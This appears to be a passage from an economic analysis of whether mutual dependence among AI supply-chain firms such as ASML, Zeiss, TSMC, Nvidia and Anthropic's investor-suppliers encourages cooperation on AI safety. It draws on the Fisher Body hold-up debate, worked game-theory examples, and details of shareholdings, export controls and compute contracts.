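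Klein and colleagues explained the 1926 purchase as a way to escape hold-up. The contract protected Fisher's investment in new machinery by stopping General Motors from taking its business elsewhere, but this also allowed Fisher to exploit General Motors. When demand for closed cars rose sharply, General Motors thought Fisher's prices were too high. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own, and by 1924 General Motors found the relationship "intolerable". Klein later added that the contract rewarded Fisher for using too much labour, since every dollar of wages earned it another 17.6 cents.

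Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found that between 1922 and 1925 Fisher built plants near General Motors factories in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing, Janesville, Oakland, Buffalo and Tarrytown. General Motors paid for the Tarrytown plant, and Coase thought it had probably paid for many of the others. He also found it ludicrous that the Fisher brothers would have harmed a company in which they held senior posts, and three of them sat on its board by 1924. Brooks, who had looked up the locations as Coase's research assistant, adds that there is no evidence that Fisher deliberately produced wastefully and some evidence that its production was efficient.

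Other historians of the case have mostly sided with Coase. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the companies trusted each other before the merger. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, attributes the merger largely to managers' fear that the brothers would leave. He argues that the brothers did hold up General Motors, but only later, as its employees.

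*Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) now accepts that the plants were in the right places, but says that Fisher held up General Motors by making it help pay for them. The contract had no terms on who should finance small plants next to General Motors' factories. When General Motors asked for some in 1922, Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to provide half the capital. The 17.6% markup was meant to cover the cost of Fisher's own capital, so Fisher earned the same markup while investing less. On this account, the clause that had protected Fisher from hold-up enabled it to carry one out. *Fisher Body revisited* (Roider, 2006) supports part of Klein's view with a model in which rising demand was pivotal to the merger, but the model's fit with the events does not show that Fisher exploited General Motors.

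Brooks replies that Fisher had good reasons to want compensation. It supplied other carmakers from its big plants in Detroit and Cleveland, and by scattering its production it risked losing those customers just as the General Motors contract ran out. Coase saw a similar quarrel in 1925 as a normal business dispute. The disagreement is partly about what "hold-up" means. Klein says it can happen without deceit, when the contract does not cover an event and one side cares too little about its reputation to refrain from profiting by it. By that definition Fisher may well have held up General Motors in 1922, though that depends on how much of the money was fair payment for its risks.

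The two companies depended on each other and still fought over money, but they kept trading and built the plants in sensible places. Firms that depend on each other don't always put this much effort into fighting. Coase describes a maker of car frames, A. O. Smith, that had a highly automated plant largely devoted to General Motors and got on well with General Motors for decades.

The shareholding helped less than one might expect, partly because the stake belonged to General Motors, while Fisher had the chance to overcharge. General Motors owned most of Fisher, so it would have got back up to 60 cents of every dollar that Fisher overcharged it. But the other shareholders, including the brothers who ran Fisher, would still have gained the remaining 40 cents.

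### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that a supplier and an AI developer each earn 50 per period from working together. Either can cheat. For example, the supplier could sell chips it promised the developer to a higher bidder. Cheating brings in an extra 30 once and ends the relationship, after which the cheat earns its outside option in every period. Both firms have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that they value money one period from now at 0.9 of what it is worth today.

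Losing 1 in every future period costs a firm 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ..., which adds up to 9. A firm will therefore cooperate if

30 ≤ 9 × (50 − outside option)

A discount factor of 0.9 means an interest rate of one ninth, so this is the condition from Baker and colleagues applied to one firm. If the outside option is worth 0, the right-hand side is 450 and the firm would lose by cheating. If it is worth 48, the right-hand side is only 18, so the firm cheats. Cheating becomes worthwhile when the outside option is worth more than about 46.7.

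If only one firm has an outside option of 48, the pair can preserve the relationship by giving that firm a larger share. It needs about 51.3 per period to stay honest, which leaves about 48.7 for its partner, who has nowhere else to go. If both firms have outside options of 48, each needs about 51.3, and together that is more than the 100 they have to share. Mutual dependence therefore keeps these firms honest with each other. One-sided dependence can too, but the more dependent firm has to accept a smaller share.

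### When the harm falls on someone else

So far the example has involved only the two firms, and the argument about Fisher Body likewise leaves out effects on outsiders such as pedestrians. But Klein and colleagues quote the economist Frank Knight, who had distinguished two problems more than fifty years earlier. One was how a corporation's members protect themselves from each other, and the other was "safeguarding the public interests against exploitation by the corporation as a unit".

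Now suppose that the developer's models do 40 of harm per period to people outside the partnership. The pair could prevent this with a safety measure, such as more testing before release, that costs 10 per period. They would split the cost equally. Society as a whole would be better off by 30, but the firms count only the harm that comes back to them, through lawsuits or lost customers, say. If they bear a share s of it, they adopt the measure only if

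40 × s ≥ 10

so they must bear at least a quarter of the harm.

This condition does not include the firms' outside options, so two firms that would go bankrupt without each other would make the same decision as two that could easily separate. Dependence gives each firm a reason not to hurt its partner, but the harm here falls on third parties.

Coase showed in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the victims would pay the firms to adopt the measure, since they would rather spend 10 than suffer 40 of harm. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson called that assumption preposterous and said the real lesson is to study a world in which bargaining is costly. The victims of an AI system might number in the millions, and many might not know that an AI system had harmed them, or which one.

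Dependence can make a safety rule easier for firms to bear, even though it gives them no reason to want one. Suppose the law makes this pair adopt the measure, so that each now earns 45, and each could earn 44 elsewhere, perhaps in a country without the law. Cooperation held before the law because 9 × (50 − 44) is 54. Now 9 × (45 − 44) is only 9, so both are tempted to cheat and leave. If they had no alternatives, they would absorb the cost and keep cooperating.

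### Threatening to cut off supply

Perhaps one partner can force the other to be safe. Suppose the supplier has to pay for 8 of the harm if its chips are involved, and the developer pays for none. The supplier then earns 42 from unsafe trade (50 − 8) and 45 from safe trade (50 − 5). It would prefer the measure, so it threatens to stop supplying the developer unless the developer agrees. Assume for now that a court would prevent either firm from cheating but that both are free to leave.

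The threat is credible only if the supplier would rather leave than continue the unsafe trade, so its outside option must be worth more than 42. (If it were worth more than 45, the supplier would leave in any case.) The developer would earn 45 by giving in, so it gives in only if its own outside option is worth less.

| Supplier's outside option | Developer's outside option | What happens |
|---|---|---|
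| 0 | 0 | The supplier is bluffing, and the unsafe trade continues |
| 43 | 0 | The developer adopts the measure |
| 43 | 47 | The developer refuses and goes elsewhere |
| 0 | 47 | The supplier is bluffing, and the unsafe trade continues |

When a supplier and a developer depend on each other completely, the developer would have to give in to a credible threat to cut off supply, but the supplier can't make one because it needs the developer too. The threat works best when the developer needs the supplier but the supplier can manage without the developer, so one-sided dependence gives the supplier more leverage over safety than mutual dependence does. A supplier's stated willingness to cut off customers, such as Nvidia's, matters only if it can do without them.

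Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasts credible commitments, which support alliances and trade, with credible threats, which are used in conflict. He says both occur mainly with irreversible, specialised investments. In this example, mutual dependence strengthens the commitment and weakens the threat.

A supplier could perhaps make its threat credible by building a reputation for following through. Klein and colleagues note that punishing a partner may hurt both sides, but that convincing others in advance that one will do so can still be rational. A chip maker with twenty similar customers might cut off one of them to convince the other nineteen that it would do the same to them. This is plausible only because no single customer matters very much to the chip maker.

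An outside option good enough to give a supplier influence over the developer's safety may also make it a less reliable supplier. Suppose the court disappears, so either firm can again gain 30 by cheating. A supplier with an outside option of 43 has a credible threat, but it also has good reason to cheat, because 9 × (45 − 43) is only 18, less than the 30 it would gain.

Even a credible threat may fail if the firms can pay each other. The safety measure costs the developer 5 and benefits the supplier by only 3, so the developer can offer the supplier 4 per period to drop its demand. Both then earn 46, compared with 45 from safe trade. The payment could be a slightly higher price for chips, which outsiders would have no reason to notice. The harm continues because the two firms together bear only 8 of the 40. If the supplier had to bear 12, it would gain 7 from safety, and the developer could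 no longer profitably pay it to drop its demand.

Leverage can also work against safety, since a supplier that bears none of the harm could threaten to cut off a developer it considers too careful.

### Reasons to think dependence could still help

The law can make firms pay for the harm they cause. If courts made the supplier and developer pay for a quarter of it, the measure would be worth adopting. Holding the supplier liable as well as the developer could be especially useful, because a young company may not be able to pay for a disaster. I think liability is the most dependable remedy in this example, but it would work just as well if the two firms hardly needed each other.

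A better argument for dependence itself is that long relationships make it cheaper for firms to check on each other. Williamson (1979) observes that firms dealing with each other repeatedly develop a shared specialised language and learn to pick up nuances, and that the people involved may come to trust one another. If this cut the cost of the safety measure from 10 to 4, the pair would need to bear a tenth of the harm instead of a quarter.

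But partners who know each other well can also help each other break rules. Williamson repeats a story from the mathematician Charles Babbage about an English manufacturer during the Napoleonic Wars, when British goods were banned from continental Europe. A German customer kept ordering in letters signed with only a first name or not at all. The manufacturer recognised the handwriting and sent the goods, and the payments always arrived. Klein and colleagues suggest that suppliers of illegal goods are likely to rely on such relationships because they can't go to court. A partner that understands a developer's systems could be very good at inspecting them or at helping the developer break rules, depending on what the partner stands to gain.

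The most serious objection to the argument so far is that an accident might destroy the joint business, in which case outside options do matter. Suppose that without the safety measure there is a probability p in each period of an accident that ends the relationship and leaves each firm with its outside option. Ignore any other harm that comes back to the firms. The measure costs each of them 5 now and protects what they would earn together later, so it is worth adopting if

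5 ≤ p × 9 × (45 − outside option)

With an outside option of 0, the measure is worth taking if the risk of an accident is above about 1.2% per period. With an outside option of 40, the risk has to be above about 11%. Firms that depend on each other would therefore take precautions against much smaller risks.

This is a point in favour of dependence, but it applies only to accidents that would end the business, not to harm the firms could survive, such as a steady stream of fraud. Bankruptcy also limits how much the firms can lose. If a disaster that killed a thousand people would bankrupt them, they might have no additional financial reason to prevent one that killed a million. And a supplier with many customers may lose only one of them to an accident.

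The effect of dependence also disappears if an accident would bring down the whole industry, for example because governments banned a type of model everywhere. The outside options would vanish too, so an independent firm would have as much to lose as a dependent one. All the firms would want somebody to prevent the accident, but each would benefit from the others' precautions whether or not it took any itself.

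## ASML, TSMC and Nvidia: the firms that make the chips

Mutual dependence is most likely to make AI firms treat each other well among the makers of chips. ASML builds the only machines that can print the finest patterns on silicon, TSMC uses them to make most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs the best-selling ones. None of the three could quickly learn to do another's work. They have cooperated for decades, with billions of euros at stake, to make more and better chips, but they appear to have made no joint commitment about the safety of AI trained on those chips.

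### Why only one company makes EUV machines

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the factory's process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25. Before extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the best machines used deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and had an NA of 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the width falls to about 12 nanometres even with a lower NA of 0.33. ASML's newest machines raise the NA to 0.55, which reduces the width to about 7 nanometres.

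Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to operate in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Customers began high-volume production with EUV only in 2019, after what ASML called a 20-year journey. KED Global's *Samsung Electronics makes 17-fold gains from investment in ASML* (2023) put the price of one machine at about $230 million and ASML's output at about 40 a year, with plans for 60.

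Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in DUV machines, but only ASML sells EUV machines. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *Strategic report* for that year. A newcomer would have to spend heavily for many years before it sold anything, and its only possible customers would be a handful of chipmakers with good reason to distrust an untried machine. ASML still expects new competitors, including some that want to make their countries self-sufficient.

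ASML also has few buyers. It sold 327 lithography machines of all kinds in 2025. Its largest customer accounted for €7.8 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales that year, or 23.9%, up from 16.6% the year before. The two largest together accounted for 38%. ASML does not name them, but the largest is probably TSMC, which KED Global described in 2023 as the top buyer of EUV machines. Customers in Taiwan accounted for 25.5% of ASML's sales in 2025.

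### The company that makes the mirrors

ASML depends on one of its own suppliers at least as much as chipmakers depend on ASML. It has about 5,100 suppliers, which provide roughly 80% of the materials and parts in its machines. Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor business of the German optics company Zeiss, is the only one that makes the lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. Zeiss SMT's output limits how many machines ASML can build. If the company stopped supplying optics for long, ASML says, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

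ASML and Zeiss SMT have an exclusive arrangement, so Zeiss SMT would presumably struggle to sell its lithography optics elsewhere. An unsigned summary on longform.social of ASML's annual report puts ASML's purchases from Zeiss at €4.4 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the entire Zeiss group earned in its 2015–16 financial year. ASML and Zeiss SMT therefore probably could not survive without each other, though the wider Zeiss group, which also makes microscopes, medical equipment and spectacle lenses, could survive without ASML.

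The optics for the newest EUV machines required investment in equipment and skills that would be worth little to anyone but ASML, which invites hold-up. Under an agreement with Zeiss, ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss SMT (ASML, 2016). It also promised, over six years, about €220 million for Zeiss SMT's research and €540 million for capital spending and other investments in the supply chain. The firms agreed to take these contributions into account when they set the price of the new optics.

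ASML and Zeiss agreed before the money was spent that ASML's contribution would count towards the price. This term addresses the kind of contractual gap that Klein blames for the trouble between General Motors and Fisher Body.

ASML's shareholding in Zeiss SMT helps less, because it reduces what either firm can gain from a fight over prices but doesn't eliminate it. If Zeiss SMT raised its prices by €100, ASML would get back about €25 through its share of the profits. If ASML forced prices down by €100, it would lose about €25 through its share of the reduced profits. Either firm could therefore still gain about €75 at the other's expense.

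Competition authorities in Germany, South Korea and China approved the deal (ASML, 2017), which was completed on 29 June 2017 (ASML, 2018). Germany's Bundeskartellamt (2017) found that the companies did not compete directly and had already worked together for some time. It also expected the big chipmakers to use their buying power to limit what the two companies could do.

The link between ASML and Zeiss SMT comes closer to integration than any other among these chip firms. The two companies do different things, cannot replace each other within a few years, share some of their profits, and had worked together for more than 30 years before the 2016 agreement. They continue to invest jointly over long periods. They began work on the new optics expecting machines in the early 2020s, and at the end of 2025 ASML was still preparing those machines for high-volume production. Mutual need does not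 fully explain their cooperation, because the firms also wrote a contract that deals directly with the most obvious source of conflict.

### When the customers bought shares

In 2012 EUV was still years from being usable in a factory. ASML had to spend a great deal on a machine that only a few companies would ever buy, and those companies could then press it for a lower price. The chipmakers worried that once their factories relied on EUV, ASML could charge them more because it was the only seller.

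In 2012, ASML invited its largest customers to fund its research for five years and buy up to 25% of its shares. Intel joined in July, followed by TSMC and Samsung. The figures below come from ASML's announcements and from *TSMC joins ASML's customer co-investment programme for innovation*, by the law firm De Brauw.

| | Research funding | Stake in ASML | Paid for the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €829 million | 15% | about €2.5 billion |
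| TSMC | €276 million | 5% | €838 million |
| Samsung | €276 million | 3% | €503 million |
| Total | €1.38 billion | 23% | €3.85 billion |

ASML returned the €3.85 billion to its other shareholders, so only the research money was extra cash for the company. Two thirds of Intel's research money was for machines that could handle silicon discs 450 millimetres across instead of 300, and one third was for EUV. Intel also placed advance orders for development and production machines.

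The customers got almost no control. Dutch foundations held the shares and gave the chipmakers certificates for them. When ASML (2012) issued the Intel and Samsung shares, it said the shareholders' agreement ruled out voting except in exceptional circumstances. TSMC's certificates also carried only limited voting rights, according to ASML. No customer could raise its holding above 19.9% for six years, and each had to keep its shares for a time. ASML said these rules would protect its independence. They probably also reassured the customers about each other, since a chipmaker that could vote 15% of the shares might have pushed ASML to deliver its machines first.

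ASML also refused to reserve the results for the firms that paid. When TSMC joined, Eric Meurice, then ASML's chief executive, said the technologies were "not restricted to our Co-Investment partners", according to ASML. Intel provided 60% of the research money and TSMC only 20%, yet by 2023 TSMC was buying the most EUV machines.

Rival chipmakers paid for research that their competitors could use for free. This is the most encouraging part of the case for anyone who hopes AI companies will pool money for safety. The chipmakers could fund the research through a supplier they shared, strict limits on voting kept any of them from taking control, and there were few enough of them that each could see that its contribution mattered. But each chipmaker expected better machines in return. Safety research that mainly protects people outside the companies funding it offers those companies much less,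 so the same arrangement would be harder to fund.

The shareholdings did not last. TSMC sold its entire stake in 2015, and its *Letter to Shareholders* reports a gain of NT$22.1 billion. Intel received nearly 63 million shares in 2012 but held only 4.7 million in October 2018, according to *Intel Corporation* (2018), an entry in the register of the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM. Bloomberg's *Samsung Sells Down Entire ASML Stake to Expand in New Arenas* (2024) reports that Samsung sold about half of its stake in 2016 and the last of it at the end of 2023.

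TSMC had sold all its ASML shares, and Intel more than 90% of its stake, before the factories started high-volume production with EUV. The firms still kept working together. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics sold remaining ASML shares in Q4, company filing shows* (2024) reports that Samsung and ASML had recently agreed to put about 1 trillion won ($750 million) into a joint research facility in South Korea. Shares seem to have helped these firms through an expensive and uncertain period, after which ordinary trade was enough. This supports the idea that mutual dependence sustains cooperation, but it is not a hard test, because cooperation is easy when everyone's sales are growing.

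### TSMC and Nvidia

Nvidia has no factories, and TSMC doesn't sell chip designs of its own in competition with its customers, so their functions are clearly complementary.

Moving a chip design from one foundry to another is slow because each design is tailored to a particular foundry's manufacturing process. The foundry gives its customers confidential rules for each process, such as the minimum width of wires and the minimum spacing between transistors. Engineers then assemble the chip from ready-made blocks of circuitry that suit that process. To move the chip, they have to lay it out again, replace many of the blocks, recheck its speed and power use, buy new masks (the plates that carry the pattern), and make and correct test versions. For a large AI chip, this can easily take more than a year, and manufacturing then takes several more months.

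The best time to change foundries is between chip generations, when the designer needs a new layout anyway. Nvidia has done this with its gaming chips. Samsung made most of those introduced in 2020, and TSMC made their successors in 2022. So Nvidia's dependence on TSMC could weaken over several years, but only if another foundry can match TSMC's quality and volume. KED Global called Samsung a "distant follower" in the foundry business.

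Nvidia also relies on TSMC for advanced packaging. An AI processor needs a lot of fast memory very close to it, so TSMC mounts the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring. For long periods, TSMC could not package as many chips as its customers wanted. Customers forecast their needs and book well ahead, sometimes with deposits. TSMC decides how many packaging lines to build and how much of their output to offer each customer, rather than auctioning the capacity.

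A big customer with firm orders has an advantage because its orders reduce the risk that TSMC's new lines will stand idle. But TSMC has good reason to keep serving Nvidia's rivals, because if it built packaging lines for Nvidia alone, Nvidia could then press it for better terms.

Outsiders can only estimate how much of each other's business TSMC and Nvidia represent. TSMC reports what share of its revenue comes from its largest customers but does not name them. The map of the AI industry by Cen and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because it counts relationships mentioned in public documents rather than measuring money or factory capacity. It is clearer that Nvidia depends more on TSMC than TSMC does on Nvidia, because TSMC also makes chips for phones, computers and Nvidia's competitors, while Nvidia has nowhere else to get its best processors in anything like the same quantity.

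Nvidia has recently become a supplier to TSMC, which now makes Nvidia's chips partly with Nvidia's own tools. *台灣AI供應鏈雙重依賴* (林, 2026) describes an arrangement that Nvidia announced on 31 May 2026. TSMC uses Nvidia's software and AI models to simulate transistors and manufacturing steps, control its processes, run its factories more efficiently and spot defects. It also uses them for computational lithography, which means calculating the mask pattern that will make the light print the intended shape.

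The Taiwanese company Wistron is in a similar position. It builds Nvidia's AI systems at a $700 million plant in Texas, and it used Nvidia software to simulate the plant and plan its production lines. 林 points out that a manufacturer thinking of leaving Nvidia would have to consider both the products it sells and the tools in its own factory, and that the cost of leaving would depend on how widely it used those tools and what could replace them.

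TSMC's dependence on Nvidia's software looks facultative. Chipmakers simulated their processes and checked for defects long before Nvidia offered to help, so losing the software would probably make TSMC slower and less efficient without stopping its factories. The software gives Nvidia a little more leverage, but far less than TSMC has from being able to stop making Nvidia's chips.

Concern for its reputation probably keeps TSMC from using that ability to extract much better terms. Every large chip designer shows TSMC its plans years in advance and builds products around TSMC's processes. If TSMC exploited Nvidia or passed its secrets to a competitor, its other customers would have reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up. This fits economists' account of relational contracts, in which the prospect of future business deters cheating. TSMC's dependence on all its customers together may therefore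 protect Nvidia better than its dependence on Nvidia alone.

### How long each firm could last without the other

The table gives rough estimates for a sudden and complete break. They assume that the rest of the industry carries on as usual.

| Break between | Effect on the supplier | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiss SMT and ASML | Loses its main customer for lithography optics; the wider Zeiss group survives | Can build machines only until its stock of optics runs out, with no replacement for many years |
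| ASML and TSMC | Loses perhaps a quarter of its sales but survives | Existing machines run for months or longer; no new EUV machines for perhaps a decade |
| TSMC and Nvidia | Loses a very large customer but survives, and sells much of the capacity to others | Sells its stock for some months, then goes a year or more without its best chips |

ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of outstanding orders, or about 14 months of sales. Some were presumably from TSMC, but other chipmakers also wanted more machines. Losing TSMC would badly hurt ASML, which says it could not cut its costs quickly in a downturn, but it would still have a business.

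If ASML left, TSMC's EUV machines would keep printing until they needed parts or repairs that only ASML could provide. TSMC could also make some patterns with DUV machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. A decade is only a guess at how long a replacement would take. ASML and its partners needed about 20 years to get EUV into mass production, but a newcomer would at least know that it can work.

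The customer is therefore the more dependent firm in both links that include TSMC. By the reasoning in the worked example, ASML should be able to demand more from TSMC, and TSMC more from Nvidia, than they could in a balanced partnership, and those demands could in principle include safety.

War or disaster seems more likely than a dispute between the firms to break the supply chain. Many of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, as are two of ASML's manufacturing sites, and ASML lists changes in relations between Taiwan and China among the risks to its business. The firms' dependence on each other would not protect them from an invasion, which would hurt all of them at once.

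### What the firms cooperate on

Chip firms have to share their plans years ahead. ASML designs its machines around the chips its customers expect to make, and has teams that work closely with each customer. The firms also coordinate capacity, because an extra TSMC factory is not much use without machines, and extra machines need mirrors from Zeiss. In January 2026, ASML (2026) reported record orders and said many customers had sharply raised their capacity plans, mainly because they had become more confident that demand for AI would last.

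Their joint research also involves public institutions. ASML signed a five-year partnership in 2025 with imec, a Belgian research centre, and takes part in projects subsidised by the European Union. Confidentiality agreements protect what the partners tell one another, which lets firms cooperate even though they also deal with each other's rivals. But the agreements also make the firms' private terms hard for outsiders to examine. If ASML had privately asked a customer for a safety measure, the public might never find out.

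ASML, Zeiss, TSMC and Nvidia do not seem to have made a public joint commitment on AI safety. The AI risks that ASML discusses at length in its annual report are risks to ASML itself: it may adopt AI too slowly, faulty systems may give it wrong answers, confidential data may leak, and new laws may raise its costs. It also says that ethical concerns about AI could reduce demand for its products. Harm to outsiders could therefore hurt a supplier too, but ASML describes no action it is taking with its customers in response.

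ASML even owns part of an AI developer. In 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French company Mistral AI, for a stake of about 11%. A shareholder of that size could ask for more testing of models before release. ASML says the partnership is for exploring the use of AI in its products, research and operations, so as to bring out better machines faster. (TSMC has approved smaller investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.)

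The same firms do cooperate on reducing another harm to outsiders, greenhouse gas emissions. ASML works with the Semiconductor Climate Consortium and a sustainability council run by the industry association SEMI. Environmental and social measures determine 20% of its leaders' long-term bonuses. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that emissions from chip production could rise fourfold by 2030 unless the industry acts together.

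Chip firms can cooperate for the benefit of people outside the industry, so a general unwillingness to do so doesn't explain their silence on AI safety. But much of the harm from emissions comes back to the firms themselves. ASML says that customers' satisfaction with its environmental progress can affect demand, and that regulators impose rules and may impose carbon taxes. Using less electricity also saves money. ASML has cut the energy its EUV machines use per wafer pass by 57% since 2018, which customers would want even if they didn't care about the climate. A chipmaker gets no such saving when an AI developer tests a model more carefully.

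Cen and colleagues note that firms at the top of the supply chain can set prices and indirectly control risks further down. ASML, for example, could threaten to stop selling to TSMC until every AI developer using TSMC's chips adopted some safety rule. But TSMC would probably not believe the threat. Carrying it out would cost ASML perhaps a quarter of its sales, and it would hurt millions of people with no connection to AI, because TSMC's factories also make chips for phones and cars.

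Nvidia is better placed to help than ASML or TSMC, because it knows which of its chips are for AI and who buys many of them. It might learn more by tracking chips after sale. ASML and TSMC are further from the harm, which seriously limits what they can do even if they want to help. That distance is also convenient for them, since every large data centre means more orders.

### Who decides where the machines go

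Export controls are a better test than statements of intent, because obeying them costs ASML money. The Dutch government requires licences to export EUV machines, the more advanced DUV machines and, since January 2025, some systems for measuring and inspecting chips. In November 2025 the European Union extended some of the Dutch requirements to all its members. The United States requires licences for items of American origin and restricts how Americans can support advanced chip factories in China. ASML had not delivered an EUV machine to China by the end of 2025.

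These restrictions are mainly about national security, not about whether developers test their models. They still show who can hold back an important part of the AI supply chain. ASML says it controls neither the licensing process nor the criteria for approval.

ASML obeyed the restrictions and sold China what they still allowed. China accounted for 36.1% of its sales in 2024 (about €10.2 billion) and 29.1% in 2025 (about €9.5 billion), still more than Taiwan or South Korea. ASML says that it aims to keep supplying customers around the world with unrestricted systems, and that it tells governments what effects their measures might have. It would like to sell more, and nothing in its conduct suggests that it held back for the sake of its partners, or that TSMC or Zeiss asked it to.

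Nobody can know what ASML would have done with its EUV machines without the law, because the law came first. But ASML was free to limit sales of the machines that the law did not cover, and its sales of those machines to China remained very large.

Dependence also made the export controls enforceable, even if the suppliers themselves had no wish to regulate anyone. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so a single Dutch licensing rule covers every new one. American rules reach foreign companies partly because those companies rely on American parts and staff. If ten companies in ten countries made EUV machines, a government that wanted to keep them out of China would have to persuade nine others.

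This advantage may shrink as governments use it. A customer that cannot buy a machine has a strong reason to develop its own, and ASML already names the drive for self-sufficiency as a source of new competition. Export controls may work well for some years and then become less effective, depending on how hard EUV is to copy.

In 2025 the American and Chinese governments discovered that they depended on each other. On 1 October the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its list. China had introduced controls on rare earth materials, which go into the magnets in ASML's machines. ASML had been preparing for a shortage since early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers. The two countries then suspended both measures for a year, until 10 November 2026, as part of a trade agreement. This is quite a good example of mutual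 dependence producing restraint, since each side could hurt the other. But each government was protecting its own supplies and markets, and the agreement relaxed a control on technology instead of adding one.

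## Anthropic and the suppliers that invest in it

In November 2026 seven suppliers of chips and computing power bought $26 billion of shares in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. ASML's 2012 fundraising had worked the other way, with customers investing in their supplier. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public for the first time, so American law required it to publish a prospectus describing its owners, debts and main contracts. Outsiders can therefore see far more of its ties to these suppliers than of those between, say, TSMC and Nvidia.

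### The $26 billion placement

The suppliers bought their shares at the public price of $83 each in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that both sales had closed. The amounts below come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The percentages are of all Anthropic's shares after the offering.

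| Buyer | What it supplies | Paid | Stake bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing and its own AI chips | $10.0 billion | 0.90% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | $10.0 billion | 0.90% |
| AMD | AI chips | $2.5 billion | 0.23% |
| Broadcom | Leased computing equipment | $1.0 billion | 0.09% |
| Micron | Fast memory for AI chips | $1.0 billion | 0.09% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | $1.0 billion | 0.09% |
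| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | $0.5 billion | 0.05% |
| Total | | $26.0 billion | 2.3% |

Google, AMD and Nvidia bought shares at least partly because of earlier deals. Google exercised an option it already held. In a July agreement to supply Anthropic with hardware, AMD pledged to invest up to $5 billion, and this purchase counts towards that total. Nvidia disclosed a plan in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors thinks it carried out with this purchase.

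Google already held a large stake and now owns about 13% of Anthropic. Amazon took no part in the placement but owns about 14.5%, plus loan notes that can convert into another 1.5 billion shares. At $83 a share, Google's holding was worth about $147 billion and Amazon's, including the notes, about $289 billion.

### Shares that carry no vote

All seven buyers received Class N shares. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public bought, so their owners gain or lose just as much when the company's value changes. But Class N shares carry no vote except where the law requires one. If a supplier sells them to an unconnected buyer, they generally become Class A shares and the new owner can vote. Unlike ASML's customers in 2012, the seven did not have to promise to keep their shares for any period,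 though American securities law limits how soon they can resell them.

Three other groups control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so public shareholders could not outvote them even if they all voted the same way. Employees have a class of shares that carries votes on only a few questions.

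A decision to hold back a dangerous model would therefore fall to the founders who run the company and to a board on which the trust's appointees have the majority. The suppliers can't vote on it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law lets the founders and directors put safety ahead of some profit. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

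It is less clear how far the trust could insist on safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published shortly before the prospectus, noted that the trust's agreement was not public and that one of its four board seats was empty.

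Investors can also exert pressure without votes. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, and investors pressed hard for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Anthropic's suppliers could similarly use their contracts and loans to press for what they want.

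### What Anthropic owes

Reports of Anthropic's computing commitments differ widely, partly because the October version of the prospectus left the totals blank. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or up to $750 billion with leased chips. Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion. The amended filing of 10 November gives $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

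That total includes some contracts that Anthropic can hardly get out of and others it could leave quite soon. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms. For Google and Microsoft, the table uses the slightly higher amounts from later filings.

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs to | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google that it fails to fix |
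| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon that it fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | 2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The three big cloud companies can collect minimum payments from Anthropic even if it leaves their computers idle. However, the money falls due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic also leases equipment from Broadcom for about $125 billion over five years.

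Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of its obligations for computing and other purchases in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030. In October 2026 its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030. That is about $107 billion less than the payments due by then, which don't include salaries.

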